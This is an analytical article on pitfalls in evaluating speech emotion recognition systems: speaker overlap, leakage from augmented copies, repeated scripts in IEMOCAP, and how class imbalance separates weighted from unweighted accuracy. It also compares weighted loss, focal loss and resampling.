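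Test data leaks into training when researchers make altered copies of recordings before splitting the data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that in the worst case, the test set consists mostly of variants of training examples. Suppose a dataset contains each recording in four versions and a researcher randomly puts 80% of the files into training. The chance that the other three versions of a test file also land outside the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so for more than 99% of test files, the system has trained on a version of the same recording. Splitting by speaker prevents this because it keeps all versions of a recording on the same side of the split.

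### The October 2026 audit

*Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, October 2026) reports the largest figures for speaker overlap. In this audit, Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested seven system designs from five papers, each with shared speakers and with held-out speakers. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 points lower with held-out speakers.

The audit tested systems on RAVDESS, EMO-DB (German, ten speakers) and SAVEE (British, four speakers), but not on IEMOCAP. It also tested one design on EARS, which has 107 speakers. In all four collections, actors perform set emotions, and the systems chose among seven or eight. The table gives accuracy with shared speakers, then with held-out speakers. It includes only one of three closely related convolutional networks, which had similar results.

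| Design | Altered copies? | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier | No | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
| Vision transformer | No | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
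| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case, which is strong evidence that scores from random splits on these collections are a poor guide to accuracy on new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu go further and conclude that most of the published performance on acted collections is "attributable to speaker recognition, not emotion recognition". Their results don't establish this, because other things besides the speakers also changed between the two conditions.

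The augmentation also differed between the two tests. In the shared-speaker test, the altered copies were made before the data was split, as in the original papers, so versions of the same recording could land in both the training and test sets. In the held-out-speaker test, only the training recordings were altered, and the test recordings were clean. The drop for EmoFormer and the convolutional networks therefore reflects the removal of two leaks, shared speakers and shared recordings. Designs without altered copies lost 6.9 to 31.4 points, and designs with them lost 29.2 to 63.1. The designs also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the copies.

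The EARS result is the clearest sign that the copies matter. EmoFormer's score fell there from 80.4% to 49.6%, and Baah-Mensah and Owusu take this as confirmation that small datasets don't explain the losses. But they used only 749 EARS clips, one for each of seven emotions from each of the 107 speakers. When a speaker's angry clip is in the test set, the training data may include that speaker's other emotions, which could still help a system, but the only examples of that speaker's anger are altered copies of the test clip.

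Holding out speakers also reduced the training data. SAVEE has four speakers, and each fold used one for testing and another for validation, leaving two for training. (The text of the audit says three, but its description of the folds implies two.) With shared speakers, the same designs trained on all four. Few systems could learn what anger sounds like in general from two people, which may be why the average loss was 45 points on SAVEE, compared with 31 on RAVDESS and 25 on EMO-DB. The smaller training set can't explain much of the loss on RAVDESS, where 19 of 24 speakers remained for training, or on EMO-DB, where eight of ten did. To separate the effect of less training data from that of speaker overlap on SAVEE, the shared-speaker version would have to train on equally few recordings, as in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues.

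Some of the systems seem not to have learned the task on SAVEE. A quarter of SAVEE clips are neutral, so labelling every clip "neutral" would give 25.0% accuracy, exactly the convolutional network's score. Emotion in SAVEE can be recognised across speakers, though. In the audit, the wav2vec 2.0 design reached an average recall of 56.1% on speakers it was not trained on. Keesing and colleagues got 57% to 60% from their better systems, including one that used only the 384 hand-chosen measurements from the 2009 competition. They normalised with the test speakers' statistics, which probably raised their scores.

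"Speaker recognition" is also a misleading name for the difference. Each RAVDESS actor recorded the same set of emotions, and no emotion makes up more than 13.3% of the clips, so a system that recognised only the actor, even perfectly, would be right at most 13.3% of the time. A system that reaches 85% must also detect differences between one actor's angry and sad voices. It learns to recognise emotions in particular people (or, with altered copies, in particular recordings), and much of what it learns does not carry over to others.

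Attempts to remove speaker information suggest the same. Gat and colleagues trained one network to identify the speaker while adjusting the encoder to make this harder. Speaker identification fell from 60.7% to 45.9%. If the shared-speaker score depended mainly on identifying people, it should have fallen too, but it rose from 78.3% to 81.0%. The held-out score rose from 71.9% to 74.2%, so the gap between the two did not shrink. Perhaps the encoder still carried enough information about the voice for the system to use.

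Choi and colleagues report a larger gain from a similar method on IEMOCAP. With eight training speakers, average recall on new speakers rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. However, the paper also gives a mean of 62.7% for the final system over ten folds, although the ten scores it lists average 59.6%. The version without the method averages 59.2%, so the real gain could be close to zero.

### Why the loss on IEMOCAP is smaller

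The number of emotions explains part of the gap between the 6- or 7-point drop on IEMOCAP and the drop of 30 or more points in the audit. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reran two of their designs on EMO-DB with only anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. The recurrent network's drop shrank from 19.1 points to 6.9, and the vision transformer's from 8.3 to 3.0. The speakers were the same, so most of the change must come from having fewer emotions to choose from. With four emotions, the drops are similar to those on IEMOCAP, although the recurrent network's results varied a great deal from speaker to speaker.

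Pretraining probably helps too. The wav2vec 2.0 design lost 6.9 points on EMO-DB, while EmoFormer and the convolutional networks, which were trained from scratch, lost 29 to 39. An encoder already trained on many people's speech doesn't have to learn from eight actors how voices vary. Three of the four IEMOCAP comparisons used such encoders, while the system by Feng and colleagues built on a speech recogniser instead.

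Scores on IEMOCAP also have less room to fall because they start lower. The listeners who labeled it often disagreed, so even a system tested on speakers from its training data gets only about 80% right, compared with more than 90% for several designs on EMO-DB. The IEMOCAP drop looks larger when measured as a relative increase in errors. The HuBERT system of Wang and colleagues misclassified 20.4% of utterances with shared speakers and 27.0% with new ones, about a third more.

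Accuracy also depends on who the new speaker is, which an average doesn't show. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the version without speaker suppression scored between 54.0% and 63.5% depending on the fold, a wider range than the usual gap between shared and held-out speakers. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) attributes the large spread of its IEMOCAP results to the difficulty of the held-out pair of speakers. Because IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, even a correct speaker-independent average is a rough estimate of performance on a new person.

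Since 2008, researchers have also been choosing designs by comparing scores on these same ten speakers, so some designs may suit these voices better than other voices. Lin and colleagues point out that they compared several versions of their system on the same five test sessions, as is normal in benchmark studies. They fixed their settings beforehand to limit this effect.

### When held-out scores are too low

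A speaker-independent IEMOCAP score can also underestimate what a method would achieve with more training data. In each fold, the system is trained on six to nine people, depending on how the data is split, while a commercial developer might have recordings of thousands.

Training on more speakers would probably help a system handle new voices. *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition* (2019) points out that when there are many training speakers, some may sound like the test speaker. One of its methods for handling new voices helped on IEMOCAP, with eight training speakers, but not on a Mandarin collection with 200.

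The additional recordings don't need emotion labels. *Multi-Task Semi-Supervised Adversarial Autoencoding for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019) describes a system trained to recognise speakers and their gender as well as emotions, with people from a collection of read speech added for the speaker and gender tasks. Emotion recognition improved markedly up to about 600 additional speakers and then levelled off. In this experiment, adding speakers also added more speech. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), a paper on software that animates faces from speech, separates the two and reports that new speakers improved generalisation much more than additional samples from the same speakers.

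However, training on many speakers doesn't make a system equally accurate for everyone. In *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) recorded 800 Japanese speakers, each performing seven emotions, and trained a system on more than 600 of them. Its accuracy on new speakers averaged 66.4% but ranged from 37.4% for one person to 90.0% for another. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) found a similar spread, with average recall above 75% for fewer than 10% of speakers and above 50% for about 60%.

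The studies above suggest that scores would be higher with thousands of training speakers, but no IEMOCAP experiment can show how much higher. The studies also don't provide a correction for published scores.

### Systems that know their users

Some systems are designed to use samples of their users' voices. For example, the owner of a voice assistant or a car could provide a few recordings, a step called enrolment. Testing such a system on speakers whose recordings it already has is fair, because it will be used with such speakers.

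Enrolment, which here means giving the system labelled clips of a new speaker, can raise accuracy by more than speaker overlap does on IEMOCAP. When Ihori and colleagues supplied seven clips, one for each emotion, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 75.7%, and the lowest accuracy for any speaker rose from 37.4% to 47.1%. Three clips with different emotions raised accuracy to 73.2%, compared with 70.0% for three neutral clips. *Audio2Face-3D* also reports that further training on one to three clips per emotion improved results more than using a single neutral clip, though both helped.

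A random split of IEMOCAP simulates enrolment poorly because it gives the system far too much labelled speech from each speaker. Each actor's 442 training utterances total about 33 minutes. In *MAJIC* (2026), an audio-only system needed 24 minutes of a new user's speech to exceed an F1 of 90%, while the proposed system, which also tracks mouth and jaw movements, needed two minutes. Performing emotions for long periods is physically and mentally tiring, according to *MAJIC*, so few customers would do it for half an hour.

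A fair test of an enrolled system would enroll each speaker with as many samples as a real user would provide, then evaluate the system on recordings of that speaker from another day. IEMOCAP doesn't allow this test because each actor took part in only one session.

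## Do repeated scripts raise the score even with new speakers?

Repeated scripts raise the scores of systems that read transcripts, even when every test speaker is new. For systems that use only sound, the one direct test on IEMOCAP found little effect. That test used hand-chosen acoustic measurements, and nobody appears to have repeated it in 2025 or 2026 with the pretrained encoders that researchers now prefer.

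All five pairs of actors performed the same three plays twice, so a line can occur up to ten times in the corpus. When a researcher holds out one session for testing, up to eight performances of that line remain in the other four. Neumann and Vu (2017), in *Attentive Convolutional Neural Network based Speech Emotion Recognition*, count 2,588 turns from the plays in the four-class subset, or 47% of it. Nearly half of a typical speaker-independent test therefore comes from plays that were also used in training.

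### One line in two sessions

Transcripts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, cover the first and second pairs of actors performing the same scenes from a play in which a son wants to marry and leave the family business. The table gives the second pair's wording of five lines and the label each pair's version received.

| Line | Label in session 1 | Label in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
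| "Must you be inspired?" | Angry | Angry |
| "How do you know he's even thinking of it?" | Neutral | Neutral |
| "The business doesn't inspire me." | Frustrated | Angry |
| "I can see that." | Frustrated | Sad |
| "Are you crazy?" | None | Angry |

A classifier trained on session 1 can learn from the transcript that "Must you be inspired?" goes with anger. When tested on session 2, it will then label the same line correctly however the second actress says it. The words themselves aren't angry, but the classifier would probably also label them angry if a customer asked a writing school the same question.

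The last three lines show that the same words don't always get the same label, but such lines often drop out of the four-class subset. Of 46 consecutive turns in session 1, 15 have one of the four labels. Only six of those 15 lines also have one of the four labels in session 2, and all six have the same label in both sessions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that memorising lines may work better on the four-class subset than on the full corpus.

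### Holding out a play

*Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* compares five-fold splits of IEMOCAP's turns made at random, by session, and by session and play. The split by session and play leaves the third play out of the training data and tests only on that play, performed by the held-out pair.

This comparison used two separate systems. One used BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, to process human transcripts. The other used pitch, loudness, voice quality and 13 numbers describing the sound spectrum. The text system scored much higher with random or session folds than with session-and-play folds, where both the speakers and the play were new. The audio system also scored higher with random folds, but its scores with session folds and session-and-play folds were similar.

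Besides changing the overlap, holding out a play left less training data and a different test set. Both of these changes also applied to the audio system, and its score barely moved, so they probably don't explain most of the drop in the text system's score.

When the test play was kept out of training, average recall was 56.0% for the audio system, 55.2% for the text system and 65.1% for the best combination of the two. Earlier IEMOCAP papers had found text well ahead of audio, which the researchers attribute to repeated dialogue. The overlap also affected their choice of text model, because the size that looked best depended on how they made the folds.

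Some newer work still allows the overlap. *GatedxLSTM* (2025), a paper on a system that uses text and sound, keeps each dialogue whole and randomly assigns the 151 dialogues to training, validation and test sets. Neighbouring turns therefore stay in the same set, but the training set can still contain another pair's performance of a test scene, or a second performance by the same pair.

### How much the words alone predict

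In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) measured how well the content of an IEMOCAP dialogue predicts its labels, but they did not count shared sentences. Their first method ignored the recording and gave every turn the most common label for its play or improvised scenario. Their second converted each transcript into numbers that represent its meaning and fitted a simple classifier to them. They took the speech scores from other papers.

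| Method | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common label for the play or scenario | 62% |
| Text classifier, automatic transcripts | 61% |
| Text classifier, human transcripts | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 67% |
| HuBERT | 68% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with other acoustic features | 71% |

Guessing would give 25%, so knowing only which scene a turn comes from helps a great deal. Part of the gain comes from the improvised scenes, which the designers wrote to produce particular emotions. Every pair improvised the same situations, so a turn that mentions a wedding proposal is likely to be happy in all five sessions. Removing the plays from the test would therefore leave some of the overlap.

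The similar scores don't show that the speech systems relied on words, since either voice or wording alone could lead to the right answer. Pešán and colleagues have stronger evidence from a different corpus, CLSE. It contains recordings of 24 people judging whether sentences made sense while memorising letters, and systems have to tell from the voice whether the speaker's mental load was low, medium or high. The researchers grouped the 1,800 recordings by wording and found only 81 different sentences. They then tested three systems on the original split and on a new one in which no sentence appeared in both training and test data.

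| System on CLSE | Original split | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each sentence | 57% | 33% |
| Winner of a 2014 competition on this corpus | 64% | 51% |
| HuBERT | 74% | 52% |

Guessing gives 33% here. HuBERT lost 22 points, the second-largest fall after the method that used only the sentence. The new split put the same speakers in training and test data, which usually raises scores, so unfamiliar voices can't explain the loss. A pretrained encoder can evidently detect which sentence someone is saying and use it as a shortcut. Pešán and colleagues did not repeat this split on IEMOCAP, and the size of the effect there remains unknown.

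### Splitting by speaker, by sentence and by both

*Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition* (Atmaja and Sasou, 2022) is the fullest comparison of such splits. All its results come from JTES rather than IEMOCAP. JTES is a Japanese corpus in which 100 speakers each read 200 sentences from Twitter. The classifier used 6,552 acoustic measurements per utterance and no transcript. In the equal-data version of the experiment, every system was trained on 14,400 utterances and tested on 400.

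| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar speakers and sentences | 89.40% |
| New speakers, familiar sentences | 86.64% |
| New speakers, new sentences | 70.65% |
| Familiar speakers, new sentences | 62.35% |

Testing on new speakers lowered the score by less than 3 points. Changing the sentences as well lowered it by another 16, even though the system used only acoustic measurements. JTES makes it unusually easy to identify the emotion by recognising the sentence, because each sentence belongs to just one emotion. In IEMOCAP, the same line can have different labels in different performances, and more than half of the four-class subset is improvised. This may be why the audio system's score fell so little in the IEMOCAP experiment.

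Atmaja and Sasou were surprised that new sentences alone were harder than new sentences and new speakers together. They suggest that the model might learn more when both are new. The choice of test sentences seems a likelier reason. The sentence-only test used one sentence per emotion, four in all, read by 100 people. The sizes of the combined test and its training set imply ten sentences per emotion, read by ten people. Four awkward sentences could lower the sentence-only score a lot, and retraining the system thirty times, as the researchers did in one experiment, would not reveal this. It is therefore uncertain which of the two tests is harder, but both were far harder than the test with new speakers and familiar sentences.

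Fixed sentences can also raise the score when each one is spoken in several emotions. All the actors in EMO-DB speak the same ten sentences. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports that the sad versions consistently have longer pauses and the angry ones are staccato. It warns that a model can learn these rhythms for particular sentences without learning how emotion sounds in general.

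### Why the plays score lower anyway

Systems do worse on IEMOCAP's plays than on its improvised scenes, the opposite of what might be expected if repeated lines make a test easier. Antoniou and colleagues list separate results for the two parts from Zhu and Li and from Xu and colleagues, and Neumann and Vu provide a third comparison. The scores are weighted accuracy.

| System | Improvised | Scripted | Difference | Split |
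|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Li | 81.18% | 71.44% | 9.7 points | Random |
| Xu and colleagues | 76.18% | 65.90% | 10.3 points | Random |
| Neumann and Vu | 62.11% | 53.19% | 8.9 points | By session |

The first two systems had the same speakers in training and test data, and both used only "excited" turns for the happy class instead of merging "happy" and "excited" turns. Their scores are therefore too high to compare with standard results. Neumann and Vu held out whole sessions and merged the labels as usual, yet they found almost the same gap.

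The plays are harder mainly because their emotions are less clear, as the lower agreement between raters suggests. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation*, also found that raters placed each emotion's valence and arousal closer to the middle of the scale in the plays, so the emotions were weaker. They suggest that actors concentrating on their lines may neglect to express the emotion.

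Other features should also make the plays easier to classify. Their vocabulary is about half as large as that of the improvised speech, 1,489 words against 2,864. The actors talk over each other in less than 5% of the scripted speech, compared with about 15% of the improvised speech, and they hesitate or repeat themselves less often. Even with these advantages and the repeated lines, the plays still scored lower than the improvised speech.

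The mix of emotions also differs, with anger much more common in the plays. This can't explain the whole gap, because Zhu and Li's unweighted accuracy, which counts each emotion equally, also fell, from 79.25% to 70.39%. But the mix does seem to affect which mistakes a system makes. Neumann and Vu's system recognised anger surprisingly well in the plays but labelled 49% of angry turns in the improvised scenes "happy".

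*THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. A system trained separately on each kind of speech got about 74% on scripted speech and 62% on improvised speech. The scripted part consists of fixed sentences that actors repeat, rather than dialogue from a play. The researchers think this may have made the labels more consistent, although familiar wording could also have helped the system.

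The low scores on the IEMOCAP plays therefore don't show that the repetition is harmless. A system might score even lower on a play that wasn't in its training data.

### Word meaning and memorised lines

Using words to recognise emotion is legitimate. People do it, and the students who labelled IEMOCAP heard the words. A system that ignored them would miss some of the evidence behind the labels.

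Words also help on speech without repeated scripts. On MSP-Podcast, with 50 test speakers who were absent from the training data, the audio system in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* had an average recall of 45.7%. The text system reached 51.0%, and the best combination 59.1%. More recently, Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared words and sound on MELD. A system that read automatic transcripts scored 51.5%, against 49.3% for one that used acoustic features. (The measure was F1, averaged in proportion to class size.)

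A fine-tuned audio encoder can use word meaning without a transcript. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) tested a wav2vec 2.0 system trained to rate valence (how pleasant a speaker's state is) and arousal (how excited the speaker is) in podcast speech. They had a speech synthesiser read the test transcripts in a neutral voice, so any emotion left in the recordings had to come from the words. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings and 0 is none, the system's score fell from 0.63 to 0.39 for valence and from 0.75 to 0.04 for arousal. The system could still judge valence to some extent from the words, but it needed the voice to judge arousal. Using the words could help a system tell anger from happiness, which are both high in arousal and differ mainly in valence.

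The system still relied partly on a shortcut. Adding a negation to a neutral phrase significantly lowered its valence rating, but negating a negative phrase did not raise the rating as it should have. In the training data, utterances with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence, and the system had apparently learned this tendency instead of how negation changes a sentence's meaning.

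Relying on words is a problem when only the voice conveys the emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested language models that accept audio and found that neutral wording made them more likely to answer "neutral" even when the voice was clearly emotional. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) measured how far three such models followed the words rather than the speaking style, on a scale from 0 (only the style) to 1 (only the words). The models varied widely, scoring 0.02, 0.32 and 0.79 after the sentences were grouped by topic.

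Researchers can check whether a system has learned word meaning or memorised lines by testing it on sentences absent from its training data. A system that has learned the meaning of "I'm so happy for you" should recognise similar sentiments in other words, but memorising "Must you be inspired?" doesn't help it with a new play. On IEMOCAP, researchers can hold out a play together with a session, or test only on improvised scenes, although the situations in those scenes recur. The researchers who held out the third play recommend either approach, especially for systems that read text. Antoniou and colleagues recommend reporting results for the scripted and improvised parts separately, which shows the difference between them but leaves the repeated lines in the training data.

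## How do uneven class sizes change the score?

A program that labels every utterance "neutral" gets a weighted accuracy (WA) of 30.9% on the four-class subset of IEMOCAP, because 1,708 of the 5,531 utterances are neutral. Its unweighted accuracy (UA) is 25%, the average of 100% recall for neutral and 0% for each of the other three emotions. Its macro-F1 is 11.8%. Any program that gives every utterance the same label has a UA of 25% on four classes, but its WA depends on how common that label is in the data.

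### How favouring common emotions raises WA

Real systems have a milder form of the same incentive whenever two emotions sound alike. In the invented example below, 300 neutral and 250 sad utterances from the four-class subset are so similar that a system has to give all 550 the same label. Its other answers are the same in both columns.

| | Labels all 550 "neutral" | Labels all 550 "sad" |
|---|---|---|
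| Neutral recall | 76.1% | 58.5% |
| Happy recall | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Sad recall | 55.4% | 78.4% |
| Angry recall | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| WA | 69.1% | 68.2% |
| UA | 67.9% | 69.3% |

If a model gives the same label to 300 neutral and 250 sad utterances because it can't tell them apart, the better label depends on the score. "Neutral" gets 50 more utterances right, so it gives the higher weighted accuracy (WA), which is the share of all utterances labeled correctly. "Sad" gives the higher unweighted accuracy (UA), which is the average of the accuracies for each class, because the 250 utterances are 23% of all the sad ones, while the 300 are only 18% of the neutral ones.

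Ordinary training leads to the behaviour in the first column. It minimises cross-entropy, a loss of −log p for each training utterance, where p is the probability the system gives to the correct emotion. If the training data contain look-alike utterances in the same proportions, the loss is lowest when the system gives neutral a probability of 300 ÷ 550, or 55%, so it answers "neutral".

Researchers can change this by weighting the loss. In *Improving Speech Emotion Recognition Through Cross Modal Attention Alignment*, Ueda, Lima and colleagues (2025) multiply each utterance's loss by the total number of training utterances divided by the number in its class. With the four-class counts, the weight is 3.24 for a neutral utterance and 5.10 for a sad one. The look-alike neutral utterances then have a total weight of about 970 and the sad ones about 1,280, so the best probability for neutral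 falls to 43% and the system answers "sad". UA rises and WA falls, although the system is no better at distinguishing the two emotions.

### When WA and UA differ

The difference between the two averages depends on the class shares and the recalls:

- WA − UA = sum over the emotions of (class share − 1 ÷ number of emotions) × recall

WA is higher than UA when a system does better on the larger classes, and lower when it does better on the smaller ones. The two are equal if all the classes are the same size, if all the recalls are the same, or if the differences happen to cancel out.

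On the four-class subset, WA − UA = 0.059 × neutral recall + 0.046 × happy recall − 0.054 × sad recall − 0.051 × angry recall. These factors are small because the largest class is only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. Even a system that got every neutral and happy utterance right and every sad and angry one wrong would have a WA of 60.5% and a UA of 50%. If recall is 20 points higher for neutral and happy speech than for sad and angry speech, WA exceeds UA by only about 2 points. The Whisper encoder had a WA of 72.9% and a UA of 73.5%, which suggests that its recall was roughly 6 points higher for sad and angry speech than for neutral and happy speech.

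A small difference between WA and UA can also hide poor recognition of a large class. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Focal Loss based Residual Convolutional Neural Network for Speech Emotion Recognition*, used only IEMOCAP's improvised scenes and left out the excited turns, so 48.8% of their utterances were neutral and 12.3% happy. With ordinary training, their system recognised 89.1% of neutral utterances but only 25.2% of happy ones. Its WA was 70.7% and its UA 56.9%, a 14-point difference that should make a reader check the results for each emotion. If recall for each emotion stayed the same on the usual four-class mix, WA would be 57.3% and UA still 56.9%. The two averages would differ by only 0.4 points, although the system would still miss three-quarters of the happy utterances.

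A similar pattern appears in *SpEmoC* (Bano, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that use video, sound and text. It measures imbalance by subtracting macro-F1 from F1 weighted by class size. The SpEmoC dataset contains film and television clips with fairly even class sizes, whereas 48% of the test utterances in MELD, a television dataset, are neutral. One system trained on MELD had a difference of 20.9 points when tested on MELD but only 3.6 on SpEmoC, even though its F1 for fear on SpEmoC was 1.6%. The same system trained on SpEmoC had a difference of 17.8 points on MELD. These results suggest that the test set's class mix affects the difference more than the training set's does, although Bano and colleagues credit balanced training data for the small differences on SpEmoC.

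### Class sizes in podcast speech

Emotions are much less evenly distributed outside a studio. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of utterances for each emotion in the corpus's final release. The percentages below exclude utterances labelled "other" or with no agreed label.

| Emotion | Utterances | Share | Share in test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79,117 | 36.6% | 58.2% |
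| Happiness | 58,684 | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| Anger | 36,260 | 16.8% | 4.6% |
| Sadness | 24,629 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| Surprise | 6,245 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Contempt | 5,985 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Disgust | 3,143 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Fear | 1,943 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

There are 41 neutral utterances for each fearful one, even though the designers tried to reduce the imbalance. They expected most podcast speech to be neutral, so they used emotion recognition software to find segments likely to be emotional. They skipped this step for test set 2, where the share of anger is less than a third of that in the whole corpus.

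With these class sizes, WA barely reflects how well a system recognises the rare emotions. Suppose a system recognises 70% of neutral, happy, angry and sad utterances and never uses the other four labels. On the whole corpus, its WA would be 64.4% and its UA 35%. The designers also made a third test set with 400 utterances of each emotion, on which WA and UA are always equal.

### Two class mixes within IEMOCAP

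The fairly even class sizes in IEMOCAP come partly from combining two kinds of recording with different mixes. According to Busso and colleagues, who designed IEMOCAP, anger accounts for 7% of the improvised turns with an agreed label and 23% of those from the plays. Their percentages give the following approximate shares for the four-class subset:

| Emotion | Improvised scenes | Plays | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
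| Neutral | 38% | 23% | 30.9% |
| Happy, including excited | 32% | 27% | 29.6% |
| Sad | 20% | 19% | 19.6% |
| Angry | 9% | 31% | 19.9% |

Always answering "neutral" gives a WA of about 38% on the improvised scenes but 23% on the plays, where anger is the most common emotion. A program given only the type of recording could answer "neutral" for improvised turns and "angry" for turns from the plays, which would give a WA and UA of about 35% each. This is a modest gain, but a system that can distinguish the two types by vocabulary or speaking style could combine this clue with the voice.

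Tests on improvised speech alone also contain few angry examples. The shares imply about 280 angry turns in the improvised scenes, or 28 per speaker. In a ten-fold test, missing one more angry turn would therefore lower anger recall in an average fold by 3 or 4 percentage points.

Zhu and Li (2022), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-scale Feature Representation*, show that WA can stay almost the same while UA falls on the improvised turns, many of which are neutral. They first split these turns at random into 80% training and 20% test data, with no validation set. Their system, GLAM, reached a WA of 81.18% and a UA of 79.25%. When they used 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data instead, WA barely changed, at 81.04%, but UA fell to 75.89%. The system must have done worse on some of the less common emotions.

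### Merging, dropping and adding classes

The choice of emotions changes both the class sizes and the difficulty of the task. The table shows the main versions of IEMOCAP, counting only turns with an agreed label.

| Version | Utterances | Largest class | Smallest class | UA of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and excited merged | 5,531 | Neutral, 30.9% | Sad, 19.6% | 25% |
| Excited only | 4,936 | Neutral, 34.6% | Excited, 21.1% | 25% |
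| Happy only | 4,490 | Neutral, 38.0% | Happy, 13.3% | 25% |
| Six classes, including frustrated | 7,380 | Frustrated, 25.1% | Happy, 8.1% | 16.7% |

A model that always gives the same answer can get a WA no higher than the share of the largest class. That limit is lowest with six classes, although happy speech is rarer there than in any other version. A WA of 60% is therefore 22 points above the limit when the happy class contains only happy turns, and 35 points above it with six classes.

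Merging happy with excited evens out the class sizes, but the system then has to give quiet contentment and loud enthusiasm the same label.

Papers don't always make clear which version they used. *Light-SERNet* (2021) describes merging happy and excited, then gives happy speech as 12.3% of the improvised turns. This matches the share without excited turns, and merging would raise it to about 32%. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) doesn't mention excited turns, but its class shares are exactly those of the happy-only version. It also defines UA as per-class accuracy averaged "by the number of samples per class", which, taken literally, is WA. Reporting the count for each class would resolve such ambiguities.

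GLAM's score is the best-known example of one that depends on this choice. Zhu and Li reported a WA of 73.70% on the plays and improvised scenes together, with only excited turns in the happy class. Antoniou and colleagues retrained the system under the same conditions and got almost the same result. When they put the happy turns back and used their recommended test, WA fell to 63.82%. They concluded that leaving out the happy turns had given an incomplete picture of the system.

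However, the recommended test also holds out speakers, which Zhu and Li's random split did not, and this alone usually lowers the score by 6 to 7 points on IEMOCAP. The happy turns would then account for only about 3 of the 9.9 points. This is a rough estimate, because GLAM didn't use a pretrained encoder and may depend more on familiar voices. Measuring the effect of the happy turns alone would require testing both versions on the same held-out speakers.

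Happy turns are plausibly harder to recognise than excited ones. Raters cast 9% of their votes for neutral when the majority label was happiness, and 4% when it was excitement. In the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, which kept the happy turns and left out the excited ones, the system with ordinary training labelled 70.5% of happy turns "neutral".

### Weighted loss, focal loss and resampling

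Weighting the loss by class size has a modest effect on the four-class subset, where a sad utterance counts 1.6 times as much as a neutral one. The weights can be far more uneven on podcast speech. *From Pretraining to Performance* (Uniyal and Abrol) lists 29,243 neutral and 1,120 fearful utterances in the training data for a 2025 competition based on MSP-Podcast. With weights inversely proportional to class size, one fearful utterance counts as much as 26 neutral ones, so a few wrong labels could do a lot of harm.

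*EMO-SUPERB* (2024) describes a gentler formula:

- Class weight = (1 − β) ÷ (1 − βⁿ)

Here n is the number of training utterances in the class and β is a setting the researcher chooses. When β is very close to 1, the weights are almost inversely proportional to class size. In the competition data, a β of 0.9999 would make a fearful utterance count about 9 times as much as a neutral one, while a β of 0.999 would make it count only 1.5 times as much.

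Focal loss weights each utterance by its difficulty instead of its class size. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is again the probability given to the correct emotion and γ (gamma) is a setting. If γ is 2 and the system gives the correct emotion a probability of 80%, the loss falls by 96%. If the probability is only 10%, the loss falls by 19%. Training therefore concentrates on utterances that the system still gets wrong. This helps rare emotions if they are also difficult, as they often are.

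Tripathi and colleagues report what happened to each emotion when they trained the same network with ordinary loss and with focal loss:

| Emotion | Share of data | Recall, ordinary loss | Recall, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Sad | 26.9% | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| Happy | 12.3% | 25.2% | 52.0% |
| Angry | 12.0% | 42.8% | 52.9% |

UA rose from 56.9% to 66.7%. The system recognised fewer neutral utterances but more of every other class, and its recall for happiness doubled. But it also labelled 15.2% of neutral utterances "sad", up from 3.7%. Given the class shares, its precision for sadness therefore fell from about 88% to 72%. The higher recall for sadness came with many more false alarms, which UA doesn't count.

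WA also rose, from 70.7% to 74.6%, though the recalls and class shares imply 73.8% for the second figure. A system that only shifted its answers towards rarer emotions would normally lose WA, so focal loss seems to have improved the network in other ways. Both versions trained for the same number of passes, which may have suited one better than the other. The experiment also didn't keep training and test speakers separate, so the gains might differ on new voices.

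*Lessons Learnt* (Tzeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared three remedies for uneven class sizes on podcast speech covering eight emotions, with a system that used both audio and transcripts. One remedy, balanced sampling, repeated utterances of rarer emotions so that every training batch contained equal numbers of each emotion.

| Remedy | Accuracy (WA) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 48.7% | 33.8% |
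| Balanced sampling | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| Focal loss | 59.2% | 33.8% |

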